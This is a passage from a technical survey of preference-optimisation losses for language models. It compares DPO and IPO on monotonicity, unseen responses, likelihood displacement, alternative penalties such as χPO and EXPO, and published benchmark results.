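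Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that extra support for a candidate never hurts it. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback violates monotonicity if and only if its regularisation coefficient is below a certain bound. DPO satisfies monotonicity at every β. Ordinary IPO with fixed sampling does too, because raising a's win rate against b raises g(a), lowers g(b) and leaves the other averages unchanged.

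Online DPO and online IPO generally have different solutions. With two responses and a win rate of p, the gaps are still log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO and (p − ½)/τ for IPO, as derived earlier. When β = τ, these gaps are equal only at p = ½, which matches a theorem of Calandriello and colleagues. The same researchers show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO, meaning the average gradient is zero at that policy.

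When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, sampling from the current policy can change DPO's ranking much as it changes IPO's. In the example with a, b and c, online DPO has a stationary point where a and b are equally likely when β is about 0.35. At β = 0.1, it has one that favours a by about 60% to 40%, whereas DPO with equal sampling produces b 99.9% of the time.

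## What neither loss controls

In nearly all the examples so far, raters compared every response the policy could write. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to a prompt, and most datasets contain only two of them. DPO and IPO depend on the policy only through the log-ratio gap h between compared responses, so neither loss determines how much probability the policy gives to responses that were not compared.

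### Equal losses, different policies

Suppose there are three responses, the reference policy is uniform, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. With τ = 1, IPO's target gap T is 0.5, so the loss is lowest when a is about 1.65 times as likely as b. All three policies in the table meet this condition.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | IPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
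| 0.411, 0.249, 0.340 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.622, 0.378, 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99 | 0 | 1.04 |

The last policy almost always writes c, which the data contain no information about. DPO's loss is also the same for all three policies. Raising τ doesn't help, because the target gap shrinks to zero as τ goes to infinity, and a policy with probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 then has the lowest possible loss.

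Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix to the IPO paper. Their reference policy is uniform over three responses, but the sampling distribution μ produces only the first two, each half the time. Any policy with the right odds between those two minimises IPO's loss, so the loss has infinitely many solutions besides the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. If the first response always beats the second and τ = 1, the right odds are 1.65:1, and every policy in the table is a solution.

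The objective restricts the probability of c much more than the loss does. It depends on how often c would beat a and b, which cannot be learned from comparisons drawn from μ. With τ = 1, the optimal policy gives c a probability of 0.23 if c would always lose and 0.44 if it would always win. The loss allows any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Theorem 2 of the IPO paper rules this out by assuming that μ and πref cover the same responses. That assumption holds when developers sample the compared responses from the reference model. But a finite dataset contains only a tiny share of the responses that model can write, so the theorem describes the case of unlimited data.

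Training starts from the reference. With one adjustable logit per response, IPO raises a's logit by 0.25, lowers b's by 0.25 and leaves c's unchanged. The result is very close to the first policy in the table, which has the smallest KL divergence of all the solutions. In a language model, however, all responses depend on the same weights, so training on a and b also changes c's probability, and the loss has no term to correct this.

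### A response that never appears

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues intended one of their small experiments to show what happens to a response that never wins. In their conference paper, the dataset, D3, consists of two comparisons, a over b and b over a, and c appears in neither. They report that DPO pushed the probability of c to zero at every coefficient, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on τ.

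These results don't follow from the dataset as printed. The gap between a and b doesn't contain c's logit, so the gradient on that logit is exactly zero under both losses, and Adam doesn't move a parameter whose gradient is always zero. The gradients on the other two logits are equal and opposite. With a uniform reference, the probability of c is therefore

1/(1 + e^(h/2) + e^(−h/2)),

where h is the gap between a and b. This is one third at h = 0, where both losses have their minimum on this dataset. For c to fall to 1%, the odds between a and b would have to reach about 9,800:1. A minibatch of nine can't contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, so h fluctuates around zero during training, but at ordinary coefficients this lowers the probability of c only slightly.

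Adding one comparison, a over c, produces the reported pattern and gives the same result as the earlier example where a and b both beat c. DPO sends the probability of c to zero at every β, while IPO gives it a probability of 0.32 for τ = 10, 0.23 for τ = 1 and 0.003 for τ = 0.1. Adding b over c instead would have the same effect, and would also fit the paper's remark that nobody compared a with c. The printed dataset is probably missing one of these comparisons, but this is hard to confirm without the code.

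The difference matters for Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that the policy should stay close to the reference on responses with little data. IPO's loss limits how far a response falls after losing a comparison, but it gives no more protection than DPO's to a response that appears in no comparison.

### Generalised preference optimisation

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Each loss averages f(βh) over the training pairs, for some function f that slopes downwards at zero, so that the first training step favours the winner. Tang and colleagues take these functions from research on classification, treating the prediction of which response won as a two-class problem.

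| Loss | f(t), where t = βh | Tail (large t) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−t)) | keeps falling |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | keeps falling |
| Hinge (used in SLiC, a 2023 method) | max(0, 1 − t) | flat |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − t)² | flat |
| IPO | (t − 1)² | rises |

IPO's minimum is at h = 1/β in this notation, so β here is twice the usual τ.

All five functions are convex, so their slope never decreases as t grows. On a pair with one recorded outcome, the tail determines where training ends. If the tail keeps falling, the gap grows without limit. If the tail is flat, training stops widening the gap once the gap reaches 1/β. If the tail rises, training also narrows any gap that is too large. On the strict order of three responses, Tang and colleagues found that at β = 1, policies trained with falling-tail losses converged to always choosing the top response, while the hinge,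 truncated quadratic and IPO losses kept the policy closer to the reference.

The truncated quadratic doesn't penalise gaps larger than the target, so it avoids IPO's compromise on the strict order. Its loss there is zero when neighbouring responses are one target gap apart, which puts the outer two responses two target gaps apart. But the loss is also zero at any wider spacing, so it doesn't reverse an overshoot.

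Tang and colleagues consider falling tails acceptable in practice because preferences between responses are almost never deterministic. This is a reasonable claim about raters, but in a dataset with one label per pair, every observed preference is deterministic.

#### The hidden squared penalty

For small gaps, a Taylor expansion approximates every smooth loss in the family:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

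The linear term rewards the policy for making the winner more likely relative to the loser. The quadratic term, which Tang and colleagues call offline regularisation, penalises the policy for moving the odds in either direction. The expansion is exact for IPO.

For DPO, f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the approximate loss is lowest at h = 2/β. This is IPO's target when τ = β/4, the same factor of four as for win rates near one half. On a unanimous pair, the approximation fails before the gap reaches 2/β. DPO's true loss is still falling there at about a quarter of its initial rate, so the gap keeps growing.

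Tang and colleagues also prove that any policy minimising a loss in this family is the optimal KL-regularised policy for some reward that fits the preference data best under the same f. This result allows the policy that writes c 99% of the time, because the data don't restrict c's reward. That policy is optimal if a's reward is 1 higher than b's and c's is about 10 higher than a's. The KL penalty applies in full, but it is weighed against a reward for c that no comparison supports.

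#### Why a penalty on pairs differs from the KL penalty

Let u(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). The gradient of ½h² is then

(u(y) − u(y′)) · (∇u(y) − ∇u(y′)).

If y and y′ are independent draws from the same distribution, this averages 2E[u∇u] − 2E[u] · E[∇u]. When that distribution is the policy itself, E[∇u] is zero because the probabilities must always sum to 1. What remains is 2E[u∇u], twice the gradient of the KL divergence. (Tang and colleagues leave out the factor of two, which doesn't affect their argument.)

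A squared penalty on pairs therefore acts like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy, as in online IPO. With a fixed dataset, it measures how far the policy has moved only on the compared responses, even if the policy has since shifted probability to other responses. In the earlier table, the squared gap is 0.25 for all three policies, while the KL divergence rises about fiftyfold from the first to the last.

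The two penalties can also conflict when the policy can't adjust each response separately. Tang and colleagues built an example in which the reference is a mixture of three bell curves along a line, and the policy can only shift that mixture left or right. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared penalty also has local minima at large shifts, so gradient descent on it could settle far from the reference. They found the example within a few random tries, which suggests that such cases aren't rare in this setting. However, training starts at the reference, where the two penalties agree closely, and in their language-model runs the penalties diverged mainly after the policy had moved far from it.

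### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The gap between winner and loser can widen while both lose probability, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. This is known as likelihood displacement, and many researchers have observed it during DPO training. Fisch and colleagues show that if no two pairs share a response, DPO's loss is at its lowest for any policy that gives every loser zero probability and every winner some probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that never appeared in training.

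#### A model that counts words

To see how training can reach such a policy, Fisch and colleagues analysed DPO on a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently from the same distribution. Training on a single pair changes each word's logit in proportion to how many more times the word occurs in the winner than in the loser. It does not directly change the logits of words that occur equally often in both.

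Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first. The winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the dog sat". Training raises the logit of "cat" by some amount s and lowers that of "dog" by s, which makes the gap h = 2s. The probability of the winner is

e^s/(2 + e^s + e^(−s))³.

As "cat" becomes more likely, the numerator grows, but "the" and "sat" become less likely because the probabilities of all the words must sum to 1. The winner's probability rises until h ≈ 1.39, then falls and drops below its starting value once h passes about 2.89.

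Fisch and colleagues prove their result for DPO, but IPO's gradient on a single pair is also a multiple of the gradient of h. IPO therefore moves the logits along the same path, except that it stops at its target gap.

| End point | Gap h | "the cat sat" (winner) | "the dog sat" (loser) | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
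| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.42% | 0.003% | 62% |
| IPO, τ = 0.05 | 10 | 0.004% | under 0.000001% | 96% |
| DPO, any β | no limit | 0 | 0 | 100% |

IPO's finite target limits the damage in this model, but only a strong regularisation coefficient τ prevents it. The winner ends up more likely than it was before training if τ is above about 0.17. At τ = 0.1, a common setting, the winner's probability falls by almost three quarters, and most of the probability goes to a meaningless response that repeats the distinguishing word.

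Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability never rises during DPO training and usually falls at every step. The probability itself can still rise, as it does early in the example. They also prove that the response made up entirely of the most distinguishing word becomes more probable relative to the winner throughout training. The winner's probability falls faster when the two responses share most of their words. Stopping training early enough to limit this fall may leave too little time to learn from pairs that differ more.

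In real language models, each token's probability depends on the preceding text, including its word order, so these models need not collapse in this way. The example shows that widening the gap can reduce the winner's probability even when the label is correct and the model has only one pair to learn.

#### The analysis in C2-DPO

*C2-DPO* links likelihood displacement to the missing KL penalty on other responses. Its analysis starts from the RLHF objective but applies the penalty only to the set S of responses in the dataset:

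E[r(y)] − β · Σ π(y) log(π(y)/πref(y)), with the sum over y in S.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. The marginal value of probability must therefore equal some common level m for every response that the policy uses. Outside S that value is just the reward, so m is at least as high as every reward outside S. Inside S it is r(y) − β log(π(y)/πref(y)) − β. Setting this equal to m gives

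π(y) = πref(y) · exp((r(y) − m)/β − 1).

For two responses in S, m and the 1 cancel from the ratio, leaving βh = r(y) − r(y′). Rafailov and colleagues substituted this relation into the Bradley–Terry model, so the modified objective leads to the same DPO loss as the original. If some response outside S has a reward at least as high as r(y), then r(y) is no higher than m, and the optimal policy cuts the probability of y to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. When S contains only two responses, some response outside S will usually be at least as good as both, so both would become less likely.

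The first result is strong evidence that DPO's loss contains no KL penalty on unseen responses, because the same loss can be derived without that penalty. The second result is weaker as an explanation of likelihood displacement, because it describes the optimum of the modified objective, and the same loss also follows from the original objective, where nothing encourages both probabilities to fall. The loss doesn't contain m or the rewards of unseen responses, so it can't drive the policy towards this particular optimum.

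*C2-DPO* also shows the same for IPO. For each pair, the loss specifies only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can approach zero while the ratio stays the same. The limited fall in the bag-of-words example therefore depends on that particular model as well as on IPO. In a language model, training on other pairs could lower both probabilities much further without changing this pair's loss.

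#### Adding a second constraint

*C2-DPO* addresses this by adding a second condition on each pair. One version penalises the square of the sum u(y_w) + u(y_l), which keeps the product of the two probabilities near its reference value. If the product stays constant while the gap widens, the winner's probability must rise and the loser's must fall. The penalty uses only quantities DPO already computes, but it still applies only to the compared responses.

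Fisch and colleagues instead add a multiple of KL(πref‖π) to DPO's loss. This reverses the usual direction of the KL divergence. It averages over the reference model's responses, so computing it requires no samples from the policy being trained. It penalises the policy for giving very low probability to any response the reference model would produce. For the three policies at the start of this section, it equals 0.02, infinity and about 2.5, so adding it to either loss would break the tie between the policies. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses.

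### The same pressure on good and bad prompts

The problems so far concern responses missing from the dataset. Hu and colleagues criticise DPO and IPO for regularising every prompt alike, a criticism that applies even when the data cover every response. To make this precise, they divide prompts into those on which the reference policy already matches some ideal policy and those on which it is far from ideal. A good method would preserve the reference policy's behaviour on the first group and improve on it in the second.

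No loss in a broad family, which includes DPO, IPO and generalised preference optimisation, can both improve on the reference policy for prompts where it does badly and preserve it for prompts where it does well. Under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, it can be proved that if the policy that minimises the loss is closer to the ideal than the reference is on the first group of prompts, it moves away from the ideal on the second.

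The slopes from the earlier section on noise show why this is so for DPO and IPO. At the start of training, when h = 0, the slope on a pair with win rate p is β(½ − p) for DPO and −2(2p − 1)T for IPO. Neither expression contains the reference odds. If 80% of raters prefer y, both methods begin by making y more likely, and each method's initial slope is the same whether the reference produces y 80% of the time or 1%.

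Hu and colleagues' alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. One is a squared loss that compares probabilities directly. Let q be the policy's probability of writing the winner given that it writes one of the two responses, and let q_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss for a pair is

(q − [λq_ref + (1 − λ)])²,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over many raters, the target for y becomes a weighted average of the reference's share and the raters' share. If the two shares are equal, the target is the same at every λ and the policy stays where it is. In a simulation with one good prompt and one bad prompt, a version of EXPO preserved the good prompt's probabilities while improving the bad one's, which DPO and IPO couldn't do.

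This advantage depends on having enough labels. Suppose the reference model produces y 80% of the time, raters also prefer y 80% of the time, and the dataset has a single label for the prompt. With λ = ½, the squared version of EXPO moves y to 90% if the label favours y and to 40% if it doesn't. IPO with τ = 1 moves it to 87% or 71%. EXPO's probabilities average to the correct 80% over many such prompts, but each one is wrong unless the network treats similar prompts alike and so averages their labels. The squared version also depends only on the odds between the compared responses, so it constrains unseen responses no more than IPO does. The other version adds KL(πref‖π), as Fisch and colleagues do, which does constrain them.

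Theorems about minimisers may not describe models whose training stops before the minimum. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraints of ordinary training can obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF. In the EXPO paper, the same four researchers give early stopping and weight decay as examples, and accept that these can make DPO's results depend on the reference in practice. That weakens the claim that DPO ignores the reference on one-sided pairs. It does less to answer the objection about good prompts, because the slope is the same for good and bad prompts from the first step. Stopping early therefore reduces the damage to good prompts only by also reducing the improvement on bad ones.

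### Replacing the KL penalty with χ²

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty would be too weak to prevent overoptimisation even if a method applied it to every response. In overoptimisation, the policy gets worse during training because it moves towards responses whose learned reward is wrong. These errors are most likely for responses that the reference rarely produces, because the data contain few examples of them.

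Their measure of this risk is the coverage coefficient,

C = E[π(y)/πref(y)],

averaged over the policy's own responses. To see why it matters, let e(y) be the error in the learned reward. The average error on the policy's responses equals the average of (π(y)/πref(y)) · e(y) on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of C times the mean squared error on the reference's responses. If the training data come from the reference model, more data will reduce the mean squared error, but a policy with a large C can still be badly misled.

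The χ² divergence of the policy from the reference is C − 1, apart from a constant factor that depends on the definition, so penalising it limits C directly. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of policy to reference probability, whereas C averages the ratio itself, so the KL divergence grows much more slowly. Suppose the policy writes one response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. If the reference writes that response once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the χ² divergence is about 250. If the reference writes it once in a million times, the KL divergence is 6.2 and the χ² divergence is about 250,000.

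Huang and colleagues build this penalty into a method called χPO by combining it with the KL penalty. With z = π(y)/πref(y) and equal weights on the two penalties, the optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β(z + log z) + a constant,

where DPO has only log z. χPO therefore needs only a small change to DPO's loss. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows the optimal policy to make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. The combined penalty allows a factor of about nine.

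The extra z also makes the loss depend on more than the odds. For the three policies at the start of this section, the difference in z + log z between a and b is 0.99, 1.23 and 0.51. The policy that writes c almost all the time therefore has the highest loss of the three, so χPO discourages moving probability away from the compared responses. But the policy that never writes c has the lowest loss, so χPO doesn't keep unseen responses near their reference probabilities. It also doesn't solve the problem of unanimous pairs by itself because, unless the method caps the difference, the loss still falls as the loser's probability goes to zero.

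Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient, so the policy χPO learns is never much worse than the reference. Earlier guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. The proof for χPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the compared responses come from the reference model. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer χPO's guarantee for general preferences, which can include cycles.

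IPO already has a crude form of this protection, because its optimal policy can change the odds by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), and this limit also applies to C. But the limit is loose when τ is small, and it doesn't apply to responses missing from the data.

*C2-DPO* suggests that an explicit penalty on unseen responses may be unnecessary, because DPO has little reason to move probability to responses very different from those in the data. In its DPO runs, which started from the Zephyr-7B model and used UltraFeedback, larger β gave smaller KL divergences, measured on 32 responses sampled from the trained policy for each test prompt. These measurements show that β can keep the policy close to the reference even though the loss ignores unseen responses. They don't answer Huang and colleagues' main objection, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a large C if it occasionally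 produces a response that the reference almost never would.

Huang and colleagues also criticise adding KL(πref‖π) to DPO's loss, as Fisch and colleagues do. They show that this can fail to give the same guarantee unless the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning that any blend of two policies in the set is also in the set. Language models don't meet this condition. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't contradict the benefits that Fisch and colleagues measured, but it means those benefits may not carry over to other data.

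## What comparisons in language models have found

DPO and IPO learn different policies on small datasets, but they produce language models of almost the same quality when researchers tune each method separately. Some of the larger differences in quality come from studies that used the same regularisation coefficient for both methods.

### Tuned separately, the methods nearly tie

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with eight preference losses. They started each run from a model already fine-tuned on good responses. For DPO and IPO, they tried six or seven coefficients and three or four learning rates in each setting, then reported the best result. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

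The models summarised Reddit posts, followed general instructions or solved mathematics problems. GPT-4o compared 500 of the summaries with ones from the dataset. The researchers tested instruction following on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, benchmarks where a language model judges each answer against a baseline model's. Answers to the mathematics tests can be checked without a judge.

| Model and training data | Measure | DPO | IPO | Best β | Best τ (target gap) |
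|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit TL;DR | Wins against dataset summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 (100) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | ArenaHard win rate | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 (500) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Average of six tests | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 (10) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | Average of six tests | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 (100) |

The largest difference is half a percentage point. The first two differences are far smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.3 points for each summary win rate and somewhat more for ArenaHard. Both methods improved greatly on their starting models, which won 36% of the summary comparisons and 2.6% on ArenaHard. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of all eight methods, at 24.5%.

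Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between DPO and IPO mattered much less than whether the loss depends on the gap between two responses' scores, as it does in both methods, or raises and lowers each response's score separately. On ArenaHard, the four gap-based methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with the 8B Llama model, and the other four scored between 13.5% and 17.3%.

The best β was between 2 and 10 times the best τ in all six settings, which include two more with UltraFeedback, and the geometric mean of the ratios was 5.6. The earlier calculation for win rates near one half gave a factor of four, so the theory predicts roughly the right conversion. The agreement is only approximate, because neighbouring values in the search often differed by a factor of two to five and the best learning rates sometimes differed too.

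### Why IPO's finite target made little difference

The best settings for UltraFeedback allowed the policy to move very far from the reference model. With τ = 0.001, IPO's target gap is 500, and reaching it would multiply the odds of the preferred response by about 10²¹⁷. A single pass through the data, about 480 steps, may end well before most pairs reach that gap.

Before that point, the two losses affect pairs similarly. The push on a pair with gap h, relative to its strength at the start of training, is 2σ(−βh) for DPO and 1 − 2τh for IPO. The table compares the best settings for the 8B Llama model with a coefficient of 0.1 for both methods. Negative values mean training narrows the gap.

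| Gap h | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, τ = 0.001 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.0001 | −19 |
| 250 | 0.64 | 0.50 | almost 0 | −49 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0 | almost 0 | −99 |

At the tuned coefficients, the pushes from DPO and IPO differ by about 6% at a gap of 100. The losses also differ in scale, but Adam removes most of that difference. The best learning rate for this model was the same for both methods. If most gaps were still below a few hundred when training stopped, DPO and IPO should have produced similar models, as they did.

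This limits what we can conclude from the near-tie about the argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The near-tie shows that a developer who tunes for benchmark scores loses little by choosing either method. But the best IPO runs may have been too short for IPO's end point to matter, so the result doesn't show that DPO's lack of one is harmless in longer runs.

### The same coefficient for both methods

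For their benchmark comparison, Xu and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using β = τ = 0.1 and five random seeds for each method. The table gives accuracy on IFEval, then the share of preference pairs on which each model favoured the better response.

| Model | IFEval: supervised only, DPO, IPO | Mathematics pairs: DPO, IPO | UltraFeedback pairs: DPO, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
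| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.1, 65.1, 64.2 | 47.0, 43.8 | 45.4, 43.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.8, 60.6, 59.7 | 61.0, 55.4 | 47.0, 42.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 70.3, 71.9, 70.3 | 55.6, 50.8 | 55.2, 45.2 |

DPO did better than IPO in every column. Its lead on IFEval is small, but it is two or three standard errors for each model. On two of the three models, IPO scored about the same as supervised fine-tuning alone.

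IPO probably did poorly because its coefficient τ was too large. With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, a hundredth of the best target that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. DPO's β was also 10 to 33 times larger than their best values, but a large β restrains DPO less than a large τ restrains IPO. At a gap of 10, DPO still widens the gap with over half its initial strength, while IPO narrows it.

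The measure of preference accuracy may also favour DPO. In their MATH experiments, Xu and colleagues count a pair as correct if the model assigns the better response a higher log-probability. This depends on the final odds, not on how far training has moved them. A long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, so many better responses start out much less probable than the worse ones. If the reference odds are e²⁰:1 against the better response, IPO with a target gap of 5 reduces them only to e¹⁵:1, and the pair still counts as wrong. This could also explain why a trained model can score below 50%.

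The difference almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on UltraChat, a large set of example conversations. DPO and IPO then had the same preference accuracy on the DeepSeek model, 49%, and nearly the same on Ministral, 48% and 47%. All the methods had similar scores on the DeepSeek model, so this test could not have revealed much of a difference.

#### Updating the reference

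In another experiment on the DeepSeek model, Xu and colleagues periodically replaced DPO's reference policy with the current policy. The best accuracy was 50% with a fixed reference, 68% with a new reference every 2,000 steps and 73% with one every 200 steps. SimPO, which has no reference policy, reached 75%.

Each update to the reference resets the gaps to zero, so pairs that had nearly stopped affecting DPO training start to affect it again. Updates would also let IPO move past its original target, as in the repeated rounds of training discussed earlier. This might help an IPO run whose target is too close, but lowering τ would too, and the policy's movement would still be measured from the original reference. The experiment doesn't show that a moving reference is better than a well-tuned fixed one.

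### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Two runs of IPO with the same τ can have very different targets, because implementations differ in how they compute the gap. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the derivations of DPO and IPO both use this sum. Some training code then divides this sum by the number of tokens. The 2024 releases of TRL, Hugging Face's popular library for preference training, did this for IPO but not for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used sums for both methods.

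If u(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)) and |y| is the number of tokens in y, the two versions of the gap are

summed: u(y_w) − u(y_l)

averaged: u(y_w)/|y_w| − u(y_l)/|y_l|.

Suppose the winner and the loser both have 200 tokens and τ = 0.1, so the target is 5.

| Version | Total change in log odds at the target | Change per token | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 5 | 0.025 | 148 |
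| Averaged | 1,000 | 5 | about 10⁴³⁴ |

The averaged target is hard to reach. No token can have a probability above 1, so if the reference model gives the winner's tokens an average log-probability of −1, that average can rise by at most 1. The loser's average must fall by the remaining 4, which would make its tokens about 55 times less likely on average. Training would usually stop long before this, and IPO would then behave much like DPO with a small β.

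When both responses have L tokens, averaging log-probabilities with coefficient τ gives the same target as summing them with τ/L. With 200 tokens, an averaged coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a summed one of 0.0005, close to the best value of 0.001 on UltraFeedback. A developer who copies "IPO with 0.1" from a paper may therefore get a sensible setting in a library that averages and a much stricter one in a library that sums. For 200-token responses, reproducing a summed target of 5 with averaged log-probabilities requires τ = 20.

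Averaging also changes what the loss measures when the responses differ in length. Suppose a winner of 200 tokens and a loser of 100 tokens both lose 100 in log-probability. The odds of one against the other stay the same, so the summed gap is still zero. The averaged gap rises to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which counts as progress under the loss even though the better response has become much less likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that a length-normalised probability is not a true probability, although normalising often makes training more stable. The proof that IPO's loss recovers the KL-regularised optimum doesn't apply to the averaged version.

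This ambiguity affects how to interpret Rho's summarisation experiment, in which IPO did badly with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Rho argued that these coefficients made the targets too strict. The best coefficient that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for summaries, 0.005, also suggests this, whereas the 0.5 that Hu and colleagues used suggests that the targets were too loose. The results from Hu and Gorbatovski may agree if 0.5 applied to averaged log-probabilities, because it would then correspond to a summed gap of 200 for responses of 200 tokens.

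### Why tuning is difficult

Neither method has a coefficient that suits every task. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 and the best τ from 0.001 to 0.05. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) tested a dense grid of DPO settings on several sizes of one model family and found that performance depended strongly on both β and the learning rate. It concludes that developers need to tune DPO for the particular model, dataset and benchmark.

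Mahadik found that the setting with the lowest validation loss was only weakly related to the best setting for benchmarks, so developers can't choose a setting by validation loss alone. The formulas help explain why, since DPO runs with very different gaps can have the same loss. IPO's loss compares the gap with a target that depends on τ, so a policy close to a poor target still has a low loss.

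The choice of benchmark also matters. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, a 2025 paper that proposes an alternative to DPO, reports that DPO's best win rate with Llama 3 8B was 64.5% against the original instruction-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2, at β = 0.01. The new method's win rate was 63.4% and varied little with the method's coefficient. But on LM Harness, a collection of tests of general abilities, the same DPO setting scored 1.5% lower on average than the new method. A developer who tunes β only for win rate may therefore choose too small a value and lose some of the model's other abilities.

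### What earlier studies found

The first comparisons were more favourable to IPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 Reddit TL;DR pairs. They tried seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

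All three methods showed overoptimisation. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. Weakly regularised runs often peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 steps, so the win rate can start to fall long before DPO's gaps approach any theoretical limit. IPO was less prone to this decline, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none. IPO also ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β.

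Rafailov and colleagues connect this result to the theoretical case for IPO, but equal β doesn't mean equal regularisation here either. Their β for IPO is twice τ, as in the notation of Tang and colleagues. At equal β and win rates near one half, IPO's optimal gap is half of DPO's, and its KL divergence is about a quarter of DPO's. Some of IPO's lower divergence would therefore appear even if DPO's regularisation worked perfectly. Runs that stay closer to the reference are also less likely to reach the point where quality starts to fall.

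Gorbatovski and colleagues later compared the methods on the same summarisation task with a newer model and found no advantage for IPO once both were tuned. The two results are compatible, because IPO may be less sensitive than DPO to a poor choice of coefficient without performing better at the best one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, found a similar tolerance on an arithmetic task in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. They first trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on correct solutions, and it reached 43.5% accuracy on new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% on unfamiliar types. They then ran DPO and IPO for two passes over 86,000 pairs, each with a correct solution as the winner and a faulty attempt as the loser.

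DPO needed a larger β to remain stable and avoid overfitting, while IPO's results changed little across the coefficients tested. A rule generated the preference labels, so they contained no disagreement, and theory predicts that the methods differ most in this case. The evidence on unfamiliar puzzles is unclear. According to the paper's text, IPO improved on the starting model, but according to the caption to the same results, neither method improved generalisation.

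IPO's low sensitivity doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since the best τ varied fiftyfold across later experiments. The finding that has held up best comes from Tang and colleagues (2024), who reported that different losses in their general family reach similar trade-offs between quality and regularisation, but at different coefficients.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested responses outside the data. They first trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences, then on one preference between two short sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, at each of three coefficients. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave different results. The experiment confirms in a trained network that IPO's finite target does not control the probability of unseen responses.

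In the language models studied, preferred responses became less likely during training. Win rates rose at first as this happened and fell only later, so a moderate fall in the probability of preferred responses is not a sign that training has failed.

### Present use

Developers of released models such as Olmo 3 still use DPO, while IPO seems to appear mostly in research, often as a baseline for new methods. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and IPO with methods that also use ratings of how much better the preferred response is. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B and measured each trained model's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

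One of their methods, RIPO, gives IPO a different target for each pair:

h = 1/(2τ) + (difference in ratings)/β₁,

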